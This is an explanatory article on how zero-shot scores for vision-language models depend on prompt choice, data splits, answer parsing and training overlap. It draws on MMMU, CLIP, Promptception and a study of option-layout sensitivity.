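# Zero-shot evaluation of vision-language models: how choosing prompts on validation data affects reported accuracy

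## What a zero-shot score measures and who chooses the prompt

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal model, is an AI system that takes images and text as input. Researchers usually score such models "zero-shot", which means without training them on the benchmark (the fixed set of test questions) or showing them solved examples. The score is normally accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. It appears in research papers, on leaderboards and in company reports on new models.

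Someone still has to decide how to present each question to the model. The text around a question, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter, is part of the prompt, and changing the wording can change the model's answer. Evaluators often try several prompts on questions they already have the answers to, then keep the prompt that scores best. Readers cannot tell from the label "zero-shot" whether evaluators did this.

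### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive model scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for text. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts, raises the similarity between the vectors of the N matching pairs, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs.

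CLIP can sort images into classes it was not trained to sort. The evaluator writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a beagle.", and picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The evaluator chooses all the wording, including the fixed part, "A photo of a", which is called a prompt template.

Generative models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini models, take an image and a question and write an answer in text. Unlike CLIP, they can handle questions that come with no list of possible answers. But their output may be a letter, a sentence or a page of reasoning, so evaluators have to find the answer in it before they can score it.

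### MMMU and its three splits

The Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning benchmark, or MMMU (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), is a widely used test of generative models. It contains 11,550 college-level questions that about 50 students gathered from textbooks, lecture materials and online sources. The questions span 30 subjects, from accounting to music, and nearly all include an image, such as a table, a chemical structure, an X-ray or a page of sheet music.

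About 94 percent of them (10,861) are multiple-choice. The other 689 are open, so the model has to answer without being given options. One example in the paper shows a logo in the shape of a multiplication sign on a grid of one-inch squares and asks for its area, which the answer key lists as "10".

MMMU accuracy is calculated over all the questions together, so disciplines with more questions count for more. Tech & Engineering has 2,784 test questions, about three times as many as Humanities & Social Science, which has 947. Random guessing gets roughly 22 percent of the validation questions right. College seniors, who could consult their textbooks but not search the internet, scored between 76.2 and 88.6 percent. GPT-4V scored about 56 percent in 2023. By January 2026 the leading models had reached the human range. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports 83.89 percent for Gemini 2.5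 Pro and 78.11, 78.70 and 79.11 percent for three other models. Small effects can change the order of those three, because one percentage point on the 900 validation questions is nine answers.

Yue and colleagues divided the questions into three splits. The development split has 150 questions, five per subject, which serve as solved examples for few-shot tests, where the model sees a few worked answers. The validation split has 900, thirty per subject. In the benchmark's code repository, MMMU-Benchmark's *MMMU Benchmark*, the team recommends this split for debugging, quick evaluations and selecting hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by a person rather than learned by the model. A prompt is one such setting. The remaining 10,500 questions form the test split, which is for the final score.

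Dividing a benchmark into validation and test splits works only if evaluators make their choices on the validation split and report their score on the test split. Hiding the test answers helps to enforce this. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) published the answers to 40 percent of the roughly 3,200 multiple-choice questions in *MMBench* and kept the rest confidential, so anyone who wants a test score has to submit predictions to a server for marking. The MMMU team ran a similar server from December 2023 but released the test answers on 12 February 2026. Anyone can now mark a model on all 10,500 test questions themselves, and only their own restraint prevents them from trying prompts on those questions until one does well.

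### From image to mark

The first accounting question in the validation split shows how a score comes about. The documentation of an evaluation tool, EvalScope's *MMMU*, reproduces it in full. The image is a table of a company's average variable costs per unit at an output of 25,000 units. The text asks for the manufacturing overhead per unit if the company makes 30,000 units instead, and offers $6, $7, $8 and $9. The key is B, $7. (Output stays inside the range for which the company's cost figures hold, so the unit cost does not change. The work lies in reading the table and in knowing which costs count as overhead.)

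The evaluator chooses the data split before running the model. EvalScope runs the 900 validation questions by default, so a user who doesn't change the setting gets a validation score.

The position of images in the input also varies. In EvalScope's version, the table comes before the question, while other MMMU questions have markers that place an image in the middle of a sentence. Image size can matter too, because the validation images range from 70 by 67 pixels to 2560 by 2133. An evaluator whose model accepts only smaller images has to shrink the large ones, which may blur the numbers in a table.

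The template is the choice that gets the most attention. EvalScope's developers put the instructions before the question, telling the model to think step by step and finish with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and the letter of an option. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which compares models of different sizes, uses a template for MMMU that starts with the question and lettered options and ends with an instruction to give only the letter, without explanation. For open questions, the closing instruction is to give only the final value or term. The same model can therefore be told to reason through the accounting question or to answer it without explanation, and both tests are zero-shot.

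Next the model generates its response, under settings that the evaluator also controls. One is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Users can set it when they start a run of the *MMMU* version in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of evaluations. Another setting limits the length of the response, so a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers.

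The last part is answer parsing, the rules that extract a final answer from the model's text. Suppose the model works through the cost table and ends with "ANSWER: B". A program finds the B, compares it with the key and records a correct answer. If the model instead writes, correctly, that overhead stays at seven dollars a unit but gives no letter, a program that looks only for a final "ANSWER" line will find nothing, while one with looser rules will match the seven dollars to option B.

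A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without giving the option letter. One MMMU question asks which of several photographs shows a panning blur, the streaked background that results when a camera follows a moving subject. GPT-4V replied that it was the image labelled "3". The correct answer is option C, "Photo 3", and Yue and colleagues list the reply as correct although it does not include the letter C. Evaluators also need a policy for responses with no recognisable answer. For multiple-choice questions, Yue and colleagues substitute a randomly chosen option.

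A little notation keeps these choices apart. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect multiple-choice scores, separates the question Q, the options C, the visual input V and the prompt P, and varies only P. Add the model m, the parsing rule g and the correct answer a. Accuracy over n questions is then:

accuracy = (number of questions for which g(m(V, Q, C, P)) = a) ÷ n

The score depends on P and g as well as the model m, so an evaluator can get a different score for the same model by changing P or g, without any training or solved examples.

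### Who picks the wording

In their 2023 experiments, Yue and colleagues, who created the benchmark, used the developer's default prompt for multiple-choice or open questions if a model had one. Otherwise, they engineered prompts on the validation split and used the most effective one in the main experiments. The paper marks results supplied by the models' developers with an asterisk. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it reports only a validation score supplied this way.

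There were practical reasons for the rule. Many open models of 2023 had learned to follow instructions in one particular format, and an unfamiliar format could lower their scores for reasons that had little to do with their knowledge of accounting or chemistry. Using the developer's default prompt was the closest thing to a fair test. Where no default existed, the researchers had to write a prompt, and trying a few versions on the validation split was more defensible than using the first draft.

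Other evaluators have chosen prompts differently. For MMBench, Liu and colleagues gave every model the same prompt to make the comparison fair. *On the Limits of Scale* also uses the same prompt for every model within each dataset. The developers of Inspect Evals state that their prompts follow MMMU's originals, though MMMU's 2023 rule allowed the prompt to differ from model to model. Yue and colleagues used "default prompt" to mean the prompt that came with the model. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026), which tests whether models answer consistently when a question changes form, the term means the template that comes with the benchmark.

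The choice of prompt can change a model's score substantially. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on *MMMU-Pro*, the MMMU team's harder follow-up benchmark with up to ten options per question. They ran models with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and reported the higher score. On the ten-option questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7 percent with the direct prompt and 55.0 percent with the reasoning prompt. VILA-1.5-40B did markedly worse with the reasoning prompt, possibly because it struggled to keep to the answer format.

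Using only the direct prompt would have lowered Claude's score by twelve points, and using only the reasoning prompt would have lowered VILA's. However, MMMU-Pro chose the better prompt on the same questions it used for the reported score, not on a separate split. With two prompts, 1,730 questions and a twelve-point gap, luck can explain very little of Claude's result. It could explain more if the evaluator had tried dozens of prompts that scored nearly the same.

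### Labelled answers in a zero-shot test

There is a good case for calling a test zero-shot even when the prompt was selected on a validation split. The model's weights don't change, the prompt contains no solved questions, and the test questions play no part in the choice if the evaluator keeps them separate. Selection can also pass very little information from the labelled answers to the prompt. Picking one of eight ready-made prompts conveys at most three bits (2³ = 8), whereas fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights to fit the answers. The information is harder to bound when an evaluator reads the model's wrong answers and rewrites the prompt in response, because the evaluator is not choosing from a fixed list.

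The case against calling such a score "zero-shot" is that the term suggests the model had only a description of the task to go on. A prompt chosen for its accuracy on 900 labelled questions is more than a description, because the answers to those questions helped to select it. A "zero-shot" test can even use more labelled data than a few-shot test. On MMMU, a few-shot test may use five solved examples, while a "zero-shot" test may have used 900 answers to settle its wording. Radford and colleagues conceded a version of this point in 2021, writing that while developing CLIP they had repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of examples, which they called "unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios".

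Both positions are partly right, but they concern different claims. A score obtained with a tuned prompt on an untouched test split is sound evidence that a model can answer college-level questions about images when asked in a suitable way. It is much weaker evidence that the model will do as well on a task for which nobody has labelled answers. The word "zero-shot" fits both claims, so a reader who sees only that word and a percentage cannot tell which one the evaluator tested.

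The meaning of a score also depends on which split it comes from. Yue and colleagues published validation and test scores side by side for most models. Where they had engineered the prompt, they used the validation questions to choose it and then to score the model with it, but they used the test questions only for scoring.

A score from a validation-tuned prompt can therefore mislead in four ways. The prompt may have won partly by luck on the validation questions, in which case it would score lower on new ones. Readers may assume that any reasonable prompt would be as accurate as the best one. People with a new task may lack the labelled questions needed to find an equally good prompt. And if evaluators tune prompts harder for one model than for another, the gap between the two scores partly reflects the difference in tuning.

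## What "no fine-tuning and no examples" rules out, and what it allows

MMMU's zero-shot rule covers only MMMU's own questions. Yue and colleagues write that models answer "without fine-tuning or few-shot demonstrations on our benchmark", so developers may still train them on other multiple-choice questions about images, even ones very similar to MMMU's.

Researchers have used "zero-shot" in at least four ways. In older computer vision research, it meant recognising classes of object the model had not seen in training. The CLIP paper used it for tests on a new dataset, even if the classes were familiar. A stricter use requires the task to be new, as when a model that has only learned to caption images has to answer questions about them. MMMU uses the term most loosely, allowing even the task to be familiar.

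### Unseen classes that models had seen

Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, shows how the older tests worked. A model trained on 40 of the animals and then had to recognise the other 10. Every animal was labelled with 85 attributes, such as whether it has stripes, so a model could learn to detect the attributes on the training animals, then pick the new animal whose attributes best fitted the image.

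Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared 13 methods for such tests and found that many of the "unseen" classes had already been seen in training. The methods worked from features, lists of numbers that summarise an image. The network that produced the features had been trained to classify 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Six of the ten test animals were among the 1,000: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. In a smaller dataset, aPY, seven of the twelve test classes overlapped. Every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the others.

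The team then made new splits with no test classes from the 1,000. A method called SAE had the highest score on the old split of Animals with Attributes, 80.6 percent, but scored 53.0 percent on the new one and came ninth. Some of the fall could be because the new test animals were harder to recognise. But the team also changed the test classes in a dataset of bird species and a dataset of scenes, where the old overlap had been small, and 25 of the 26 scores moved by less than four points. That suggests the overlap caused much of the fall, although swapping bird species should matter less anyway, because they resemble one another more than a pig resembles a leopard.

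Excluding test classes that share a name with a training class may not be enough. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021), which is about recognising actions in videos, also excludes test classes that are very similar to training classes in meaning or appearance.

Xian and colleagues also said that researchers should choose a method's settings on a separate set of validation classes, because tuning on the test classes "violates the zero-shot assumption". When they tried to reproduce a published score of 76.3 percent for a method called SSE on Animals with Attributes, they got 64.9 percent. Tuning the settings on the test set raised this to 73.8 percent.

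Choosing a prompt on MMMU's validation split is a milder case, because the evaluator doesn't use the test questions. But the validation questions cover the same 30 subjects in the same formats, so a prompt that scores best on them is already adapted to the kind of question in the test. In Animals with Attributes, the validation animals were different from the test animals, so settings that suited one group might not suit the other.

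### A new dataset with familiar classes

Radford and colleagues acknowledged using "zero-shot" more broadly than was usual in computer vision. They wanted to measure how well a model could take on new tasks, and they treated each unseen dataset as a stand-in for a task. CLIP reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

CLIP's training data very likely included captioned pictures of most ImageNet classes, though, so its ImageNet test was not zero-shot by the older standard. To build the training set, the team searched for images with text using 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. The queries included the entries in WordNet, the database of word meanings on which ImageNet's classes are based.

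Some of the datasets also represented a task poorly. Radford and colleagues noted that SVHN tests reading street numbers in Google Street View photos, while CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, corresponds to no obvious real task. They thought datasets like CIFAR-10 mainly tested whether CLIP could handle a different kind of image.

CLIP did much worse when the images were unlike its training data. It recognised 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. A search of the training data found almost no similar images. A zero-shot score can depend as much on what the training data covered as on how well the model handles something new.

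### Practice at the task

Developers of generative models often add a training stage called instruction tuning, in which they fine-tune the model on many datasets rewritten as instructions and answers. *InstructBLIP* (2023) gathered 26 public datasets in 11 categories, including captioning, visual reasoning and several kinds of question answering, and wrote 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task. It trained the model on some of the datasets ("held-in") and kept the others ("held-out") for testing.

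A score on a held-out dataset is zero-shot in the sense CLIP's developers used. On a held-in dataset, the model has been trained on the training split, so its score on the test split is an ordinary fine-tuned result. In both cases the prompt contains an image, an instruction and no solved examples, so an evaluator who looked only at the prompt would call both scores zero-shot.

A held-out benchmark can also be very similar to data the model has trained on. MMBench includes 179 images from COCO, a photo collection, and 156 from ScienceQA, which contains school science questions. Liu and colleagues took such images from validation sets, which developers are not supposed to train on, and wrote their own questions. But a model may still have trained on the same kind of picture in the rest of COCO or ScienceQA.

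Outsiders often cannot check what a model was trained on. InternLM-XComposer2 had the best overall score on MMBench's test split, 78.1 percent. Liu and colleagues mark it as trained partly on in-house data, so readers can't tell how closely its training data resembled the test questions. Using in-house data is not a sign of cheating.

Training on related tasks does not always improve a model's score. InstructBLIP started from the weights of an earlier model, BLIP-2, and was then tuned on captions and general questions about images, so the difference between their scores gives a rough idea of what the tuning added. On the test split of MMMU, which consists of college-level questions about images, the larger version of InstructBLIP scored 33.8 percent and the matching BLIP-2 scored 34.0 percent. The smaller versions scored 30.6 and 31.0 percent, so the tuning made no visible difference at either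 size.

Training on tasks like those in the test can distort comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They do not consider this malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves. A developer who expects users to ask questions about charts has good reason to train a model on charts. But if one model has had more of this training than another, its higher score may not mean that it is more capable in general.

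Their solution is to fine-tune all the models on the same task-relevant data before testing them. They applied it to text models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. A chart from their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, shows that newer models get more accuracy from the same amount of training compute before this fine-tuning, but follow the same trend as older models after it. The newer models' apparent advantage on MMLU therefore came largely from practice at the task. After the fine-tuning, accuracy also starts to rise at much smaller model sizes, which bears on claims that abilities emerge suddenly in large models.

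If evaluators can't tell how much each model has already been trained for a task, training all the models for it may be fairer than training none. This goes against the intuition behind zero-shot testing.

But the method needs suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that results on reasoning tasks can change substantially with the choice of training data. Even MMLU's own training data is a poor match, because it focuses on reading comprehension while the test covers general knowledge. MMMU has 150 development questions but no training split, so evaluators who wanted to make this adjustment would have to find data elsewhere. The paper proposes a version of the method that uses reinforcement learning and needs no training set.

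*Task Contamination* (2023) concluded that even small sets of task examples in a model's fine-tuning data can improve its performance and so compromise a zero-shot test. The paper used pattern matching, followed by manual inspection, to look for examples of particular classification tasks in the fine-tuning data of two text models, Alpaca and Vicuna. It then compared their scores with those of LLaMA, the model both were fine-tuned from. The evidence is only suggestive, because fine-tuning changed more than the models' exposure to those tasks.

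### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model has trained on the test questions, with or without the answers. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for text models, distinguishes contamination from training on related tasks and describes how developers guard against contamination. The team behind one fine-tuning collection removed 44 tasks related to MMLU. The developers of Tulu 3, a family of text models, exclude a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2 percent of their evaluation suite. Such checks take a lot of work; the study's own audit covered 6,072,160 examples from 309 tasks. Outsiders can't run one if a developer keeps its training data private.

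Radford and colleagues checked 35 image datasets for overlap with CLIP's training data. For each dataset, they used a program to find near-duplicates of the test images and inspected the matches to set a threshold. They then compared CLIP's accuracy on the full dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no match. The difference is an estimate of how much the duplicates raised the score.

The effect was small. The median overlap was 2.2 percent of a dataset, and overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photos in which 12.1 percent of the images had a match. The program may have missed some duplicates, and the team could not check how many it missed among 400 million training images. The matched images may also have been easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the matches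 were plain black frames, so CLIP seemed to do about 20 points worse on the matched data.

These results may not carry over to generative models. The dataset with the most overlap, at 21.5 percent, was Country211, which asks where a photo was taken. Its duplicates raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions in CLIP's training data often did not mention the location. But a textbook question copied onto a website may well have its answer next to it, so a generative model could be trained on both.

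The MMMU team told the students who gathered the questions to prefer ones whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of a textbook, so that a model's training data would be less likely to contain a question and its answer together. This precaution offers less protection for models trained since February 2026, when the team published the test answers.

Contamination and prompt selection can both inflate a score, but they need different remedies. Testing the chosen prompt on other questions from the same source would show whether it won by luck on the validation split. But if the model trained on those questions, the score could still be too high, even with a prompt that nobody tuned.

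### What solved examples add

Solved examples can teach a model something new, but they also show what the task is, which answers are possible, and whether to reply with a letter, a number or a sentence. A model that already has the skill may score higher with examples just because they clarify the task and the expected form of the answer. A well-written prompt can provide much of the same information.

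Narrowing the possible answers can raise accuracy a lot. In older zero-shot tests, methods usually chose only among the unseen classes. Xian and colleagues also tested them with all the classes as options, including those from training. On Animals with Attributes, this cut the accuracy of a method called ALE on the unseen animals from 59.9 to 16.8 percent. ALE had not changed, but it now often mistook unseen animals for ones it had trained on. Listing the options in a multiple-choice question helps a model in a similar way.

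Examples can also show the form of an answer without showing how to solve the problem. DeepMind reportedly put two solved examples in the "zero-shot" prompts for Flamingo, its 2022 model, but removed the images. Such examples can't teach a model to read a picture, but they show it what sort of question to expect and how long the answer should be. Under MMMU's definition, they would still count as demonstrations. Flamingo's protocol was reportedly stricter than MMMU's in another way, because DeepMind made its design choices on one group of benchmarks and kept a separate group for testing.

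Yue and colleagues gave solved questions from MMMU's development split as examples to OpenFlamingo and Otter, two open models that accept few-shot prompts, and neither improved. OpenFlamingo scored 26.3 percent with no examples and as low as 25.6 percent with a few. Otter scored 29.1 percent with no examples, 27.6 percent with one, and 25.8 percent with three or five, which is the same score as always choosing the most frequent option for each subject.

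The team concluded that the few-shot ability of open models was very weak, and suggested that the questions might be too hard for them. Both explanations are plausible. OpenFlamingo's drop is also small enough to be mostly chance, since the standard error of a score near 26 percent on 10,500 questions is about 0.4 points. Otter's drop is too large for that. But both models were close to guessing even without examples, so the experiment is weak evidence of how examples would affect a model that can answer most of the questions.

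On MMBench, Liu and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, and reported "no encouraging results". They gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the examples lowered scores or just failed to raise them. The choice of examples also affects scores, and an evaluator can tune it on validation questions like any other part of the prompt.

### Why CLIP got worse with a few examples

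In few-shot evaluations of CLIP, researchers use labelled images to fit a small classifier that takes CLIP's image vectors as input, rather than putting the images in a prompt. A four-shot classifier uses four labelled images per class.

Radford and colleagues compared such classifiers with zero-shot CLIP on 20 datasets. On average, CLIP needed four labelled images per class to match its zero-shot accuracy, so it did worse with one or two images per class than with none. On ImageNet it needed 16 per class, or about 16,000 images in total. On a set of flower photos and a set of satellite images, one image per class was enough to beat the zero-shot score, but on another dataset, matching it would have taken an estimated 184 images per class.

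The drop occurs because the few-shot classifier does not use the class names that zero-shot CLIP gets, so it has to work out each class from the pictures. If the only example for the class "beagle" shows a beagle on a sofa, nothing in the picture indicates whether the class is the dog or the sofa. The team tried to combine the two approaches by keeping the few-shot classifier close to the zero-shot one. When they tuned how close it should stay, the best setting was often so strict that the examples had almost no effect.

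People responded to examples very differently. Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort 3,669 photos of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. With no examples, they got 54 percent right on average. One photo of each breed raised this to 76 percent, and a second photo added almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came on photos they had been unsure about. They could already tell the animals apart, and one photo was enough to match many of the breed names to them.

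### When a zero-shot score is too low or too high

A zero-shot score understates what a model can do if the model has the skill but does the wrong task or answers in the wrong format. The score can also be too low when the task is hard to describe in words, which Radford and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation of CLIP. It is a poor guide for users who have labelled data and plan to train on it. On most of the datasets in the CLIP paper, a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors with all the training data scored 10 to 25 points higher than zero-shot CLIP.

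Readers can overestimate a model from its score if they assume that the task was new to it. On the pet photos, CLIP scored 93.5 percent, while people without examples scored 54 percent. But CLIP's training images probably included many pets captioned with their breed names. So although CLIP was better at naming breeds, it might not be better than people at learning a breed that neither had seen before.

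Fine-tuned scores can be misleading too. Fitting a classifier on ImageNet's training images raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4 percent, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on seven other datasets. Those datasets have many of the same kinds of object but different sorts of image, such as sketches and unusual photos. The lower, zero-shot score would have been a better guide to how CLIP would do on unfamiliar images.

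## How wording and layout change a model's answers

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. Two studies from late 2025 measured it in generative models. One mainly changed the instructions around the question, and the other changed only the labels and punctuation of the answer options.

### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

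*Promptception*, published in September 2025, tested 61 prompts on ten models and three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar, MVBench and a four-option version of MMMU-Pro. MMStar has 1,500 questions about single images, chosen so that the text alone does not reveal the answer. MVBench's questions are about videos.

The baseline prompt adds one sentence after the options: "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other prompts move this sentence, misspell it, or wrap the whole question in JSON. Others ask for step-by-step reasoning, give the model a role, offer a $100 tip, or threaten a penalty for mistakes.

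To estimate how a model does with a typical prompt, the team sorted its N scores from lowest, X(1), to highest, X(N). They dropped a tenth at each end and averaged the rest:

trimmed mean = (X(k+1) + X(k+2) + … + X(N−k)) ÷ (N − 2k), where k is 0.1 × N, rounded

Two of the 61 prompts were only for videos, so each model has 59 scores on MMStar and MMMU-Pro and 61 on MVBench. In both cases k is 6, so the trimmed mean averages the middle 47 scores on the first two benchmarks and the middle 49 on MVBench. The table gives the baseline score first and the trimmed mean second, in percent.

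| Model | MMStar | MMMU-Pro | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.5 / 60.5 | 43.1 / 43.0 | 56.5 / 56.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0 / 55.6 | 45.8 / 44.2 | 66.2 / 66.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.9 / 52.8 | 41.8 / 39.0 | 53.9 / 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.7 / 49.2 | – | – |
| Molmo-7B | 55.9 / 53.2 | – | – |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 / 43.6 | 36.6 / 33.1 | 60.6 / 58.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5 / 61.6 | 49.5 / 47.8 | 68.3 / 68.2 |
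| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 / 67.2 | 59.3 / 57.9 | 70.8 / 71.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 / 55.5 | 53.5 / 57.8 | 59.0 / 60.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5 / 53.3 | 58.3 / 57.0 | 52.2 / 53.4 |

The simplest prompt helps some models and hurts others. Compared with a typical prompt, it lowers GPT-4o's score on MMMU-Pro by about four points and raises InternVL2.5-1B's score on MMStar by more than six. With the baseline prompt, InternVL2.5-38B beats GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro by 5.8 points. On the trimmed mean, the two are level. When each model is given its best prompt out of the 59, GPT-4o wins by 68.0 to 59.9.

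Random variation between runs explains little of this. When the team ran the open models three times on MMStar, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points. The MVBench scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are less certain, because the team tested these two models on only 100 videos to save money.

A model's best-to-typical gap is the difference in true accuracy between its best prompt and an average reasonable one. On MMMU-Pro, this gap appears to be about ten points for GPT-4o (68.0 against 57.8) and little more than one for LLaVA-OneVision (44.2 against 43.0). Both estimates are probably a little high, since the best of 59 scores is usually partly due to luck.

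### Prompts that were meant to mislead

The full range of scores exaggerates the effect of ordinary rewording, because some of the prompts were deliberately misleading. The team classed 18 of the 61 prompts as "negative", including the misleading ones and others that were just long or badly written. One misleading prompt includes the false statement that option C was correct in 70 percent of similar questions. Another ends with "(A/A/A/A)", which cut Molmo's MMStar score from 55.9 to 35.4 percent.

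A third prompt adds options such as "Not sure" and "I'll answer later". With these options, Qwen2-VL's score on MMMU-Pro fell from 45.8 to 35.4 percent. A model that chooses "Not sure" earns no marks, even if it would otherwise have guessed.

The largest drops came from a prompt telling the model to act as a careless student who rushes and often makes mistakes. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o fell to 39.6 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18.3 percent. Random guessing among four options would get about 25 percent, so Gemini probably recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.1 percent, the same as with the baseline prompt, so the models that were more sensitive to this prompt were better at following its instruction.

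The trimmed mean drops the six highest and six lowest scores, which excludes extreme results like these but still counts many of the negative prompts. GPT-4o's middle 47 scores on MMMU-Pro ranged from 52.7 to 62.0 percent.

Bad spelling did surprisingly little harm. The prompt "Ansr with the optin lttr from the givn choics direly." changed GPT-4o's MMMU-Pro score by 0.2 points. Among open models, InternVL2.5-1B lost 3.5 points on MMStar, but no other score on any benchmark moved by more than 1.6 points. *Promptception* still advises against poor writing in prompts for open models.

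### Open and proprietary models

Most open models did slightly better with the baseline prompt than with a typical prompt, while GPT-4o and Gemini usually did worse. The proprietary models' scores also varied more within every category of prompt. The team attributes this to more training in following instructions, which makes these models respond more to changes in the instructions.

That explanation must be incomplete, because InternVL2.5-1B was also very sensitive. Telling it to act as a seasoned politician cut its MMStar score from 50.0 to 28.7 percent. The 8B and 38B versions were much steadier, with little difference between them. The team suggests that very small models depend more on familiar wording because they keep track of context less well.

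The comparison between open and proprietary models is flawed because they did not always get the same prompt. Many prompts told open models to respond only with a letter but let proprietary models write more, as long as they gave the answer in a set form. Open models therefore had no room to write down their reasoning when told to think step by step, which probably explains why step-by-step prompts rarely helped them.

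One prompt, for which the paper lists a single version, gives a fairer comparison. It says only that the last line of the response should contain the answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o gained 12.7 points over its baseline on MMMU-Pro and Gemini gained 7.5, while all six open models lost between 0.8 and 4.1 points. So GPT-4o and Gemini did respond differently from these open models, at least when the prompt allowed reasoning before the answer, but results from the full set of prompts don't reliably show how large the difference is.

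### Forty-eight layouts

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, made much smaller changes. (VQA stands for visual question answering.) Their paper, first posted in November 2025, varies three things:

- the option labels: A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 or I/II/III/IV
- the punctuation around each label: "A:", "A.", "A)" or "(A)"
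- what separates the options: a line break, a comma or a semicolon

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 layouts. None of them adds information or misleads, so the study avoids the main difficulty in interpreting *Promptception*'s range.

The team also controlled for the order of the options, since models often favour certain positions. They asked each question as many times as it had options, moving every option along one place each time. They turned off random sampling and kept the instruction the same except for the labels it listed. The tests covered seven models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters and five datasets, for a total of 6.8 million question evaluations.

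The largest change was on A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 questions that require general knowledge as well as the image. The table compares two of the layouts, which Rosenthal and colleagues picked to show the worst case.

| Model | "(a)", on separate lines | Rank | "A.", separated by commas | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.4% | 6 | 89.9% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 1 | 87.3% | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.3% | 5 | 83.6% | 3 |
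| Phi-4 | 82.6% | 2 | 82.8% | 4 |
| Gemma-3 | 78.1% | 4 | 78.0% | 5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.7% | 3 | 76.9% | 6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.3% | 7 | 73.8% | 7 |

LLaVA-OneVision gained more than 47 points and went from second-last to first. The layout that lowered its score is the standard one for A-OKVQA, so an evaluator who followed the benchmark's conventions would have concluded that the model was weak.

Most of that drop in accuracy, however, came from replies that were not valid labels. With "(a)" on separate lines, only 47.5 percent of LLaVA-OneVision's replies matched one of the four labels exactly, as the marking rule required. About 89 percent of those valid replies were correct, nearly the same accuracy as with the better layout.

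Layout can also change which option a model picks. LLaVA-OneVision scored 91.1 percent with letter labels ("A.") on separate lines, but 59.9 percent with Roman numerals ("I."). More than 99 percent of its replies with Roman numerals were valid, but it tended to favour particular labels whatever the question.

Other models varied much less. Across all 48 layouts on A-OKVQA, Gemma-3's accuracy stayed between 77.1 and 78.7 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL's between 85.1 and 88.2 percent. Even a range of two or three points can change the ranking of models with similar accuracy.

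No model kept the same rank throughout on either A-OKVQA or MME-RealWorld-Lite. On MMBench and V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL always came first while the models below it changed places. The rankings were most stable on HRBench-4K, a set of questions about high-resolution images.

### Larger models

The team ran larger models, and two small ones from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 family, on V\*Bench, which tests whether models can find small details in large images. These are their scores over the 48 layouts.

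| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 77.4% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 59.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 70.1% | 71.8% |

Accuracy varied less across layouts for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one, but Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The 7B Qwen model beat the 32B one in seven of the 48 layouts, so an evaluator who tried only one of those seven would have ranked the two models wrongly. GPT-5.2-mini beat GPT-5.2-nano in every layout, and Gemma-3-27B always beat Gemma-3-4B. Layout matters most when two models have similar accuracy, and it did not come close to reversing a ten-point lead here.

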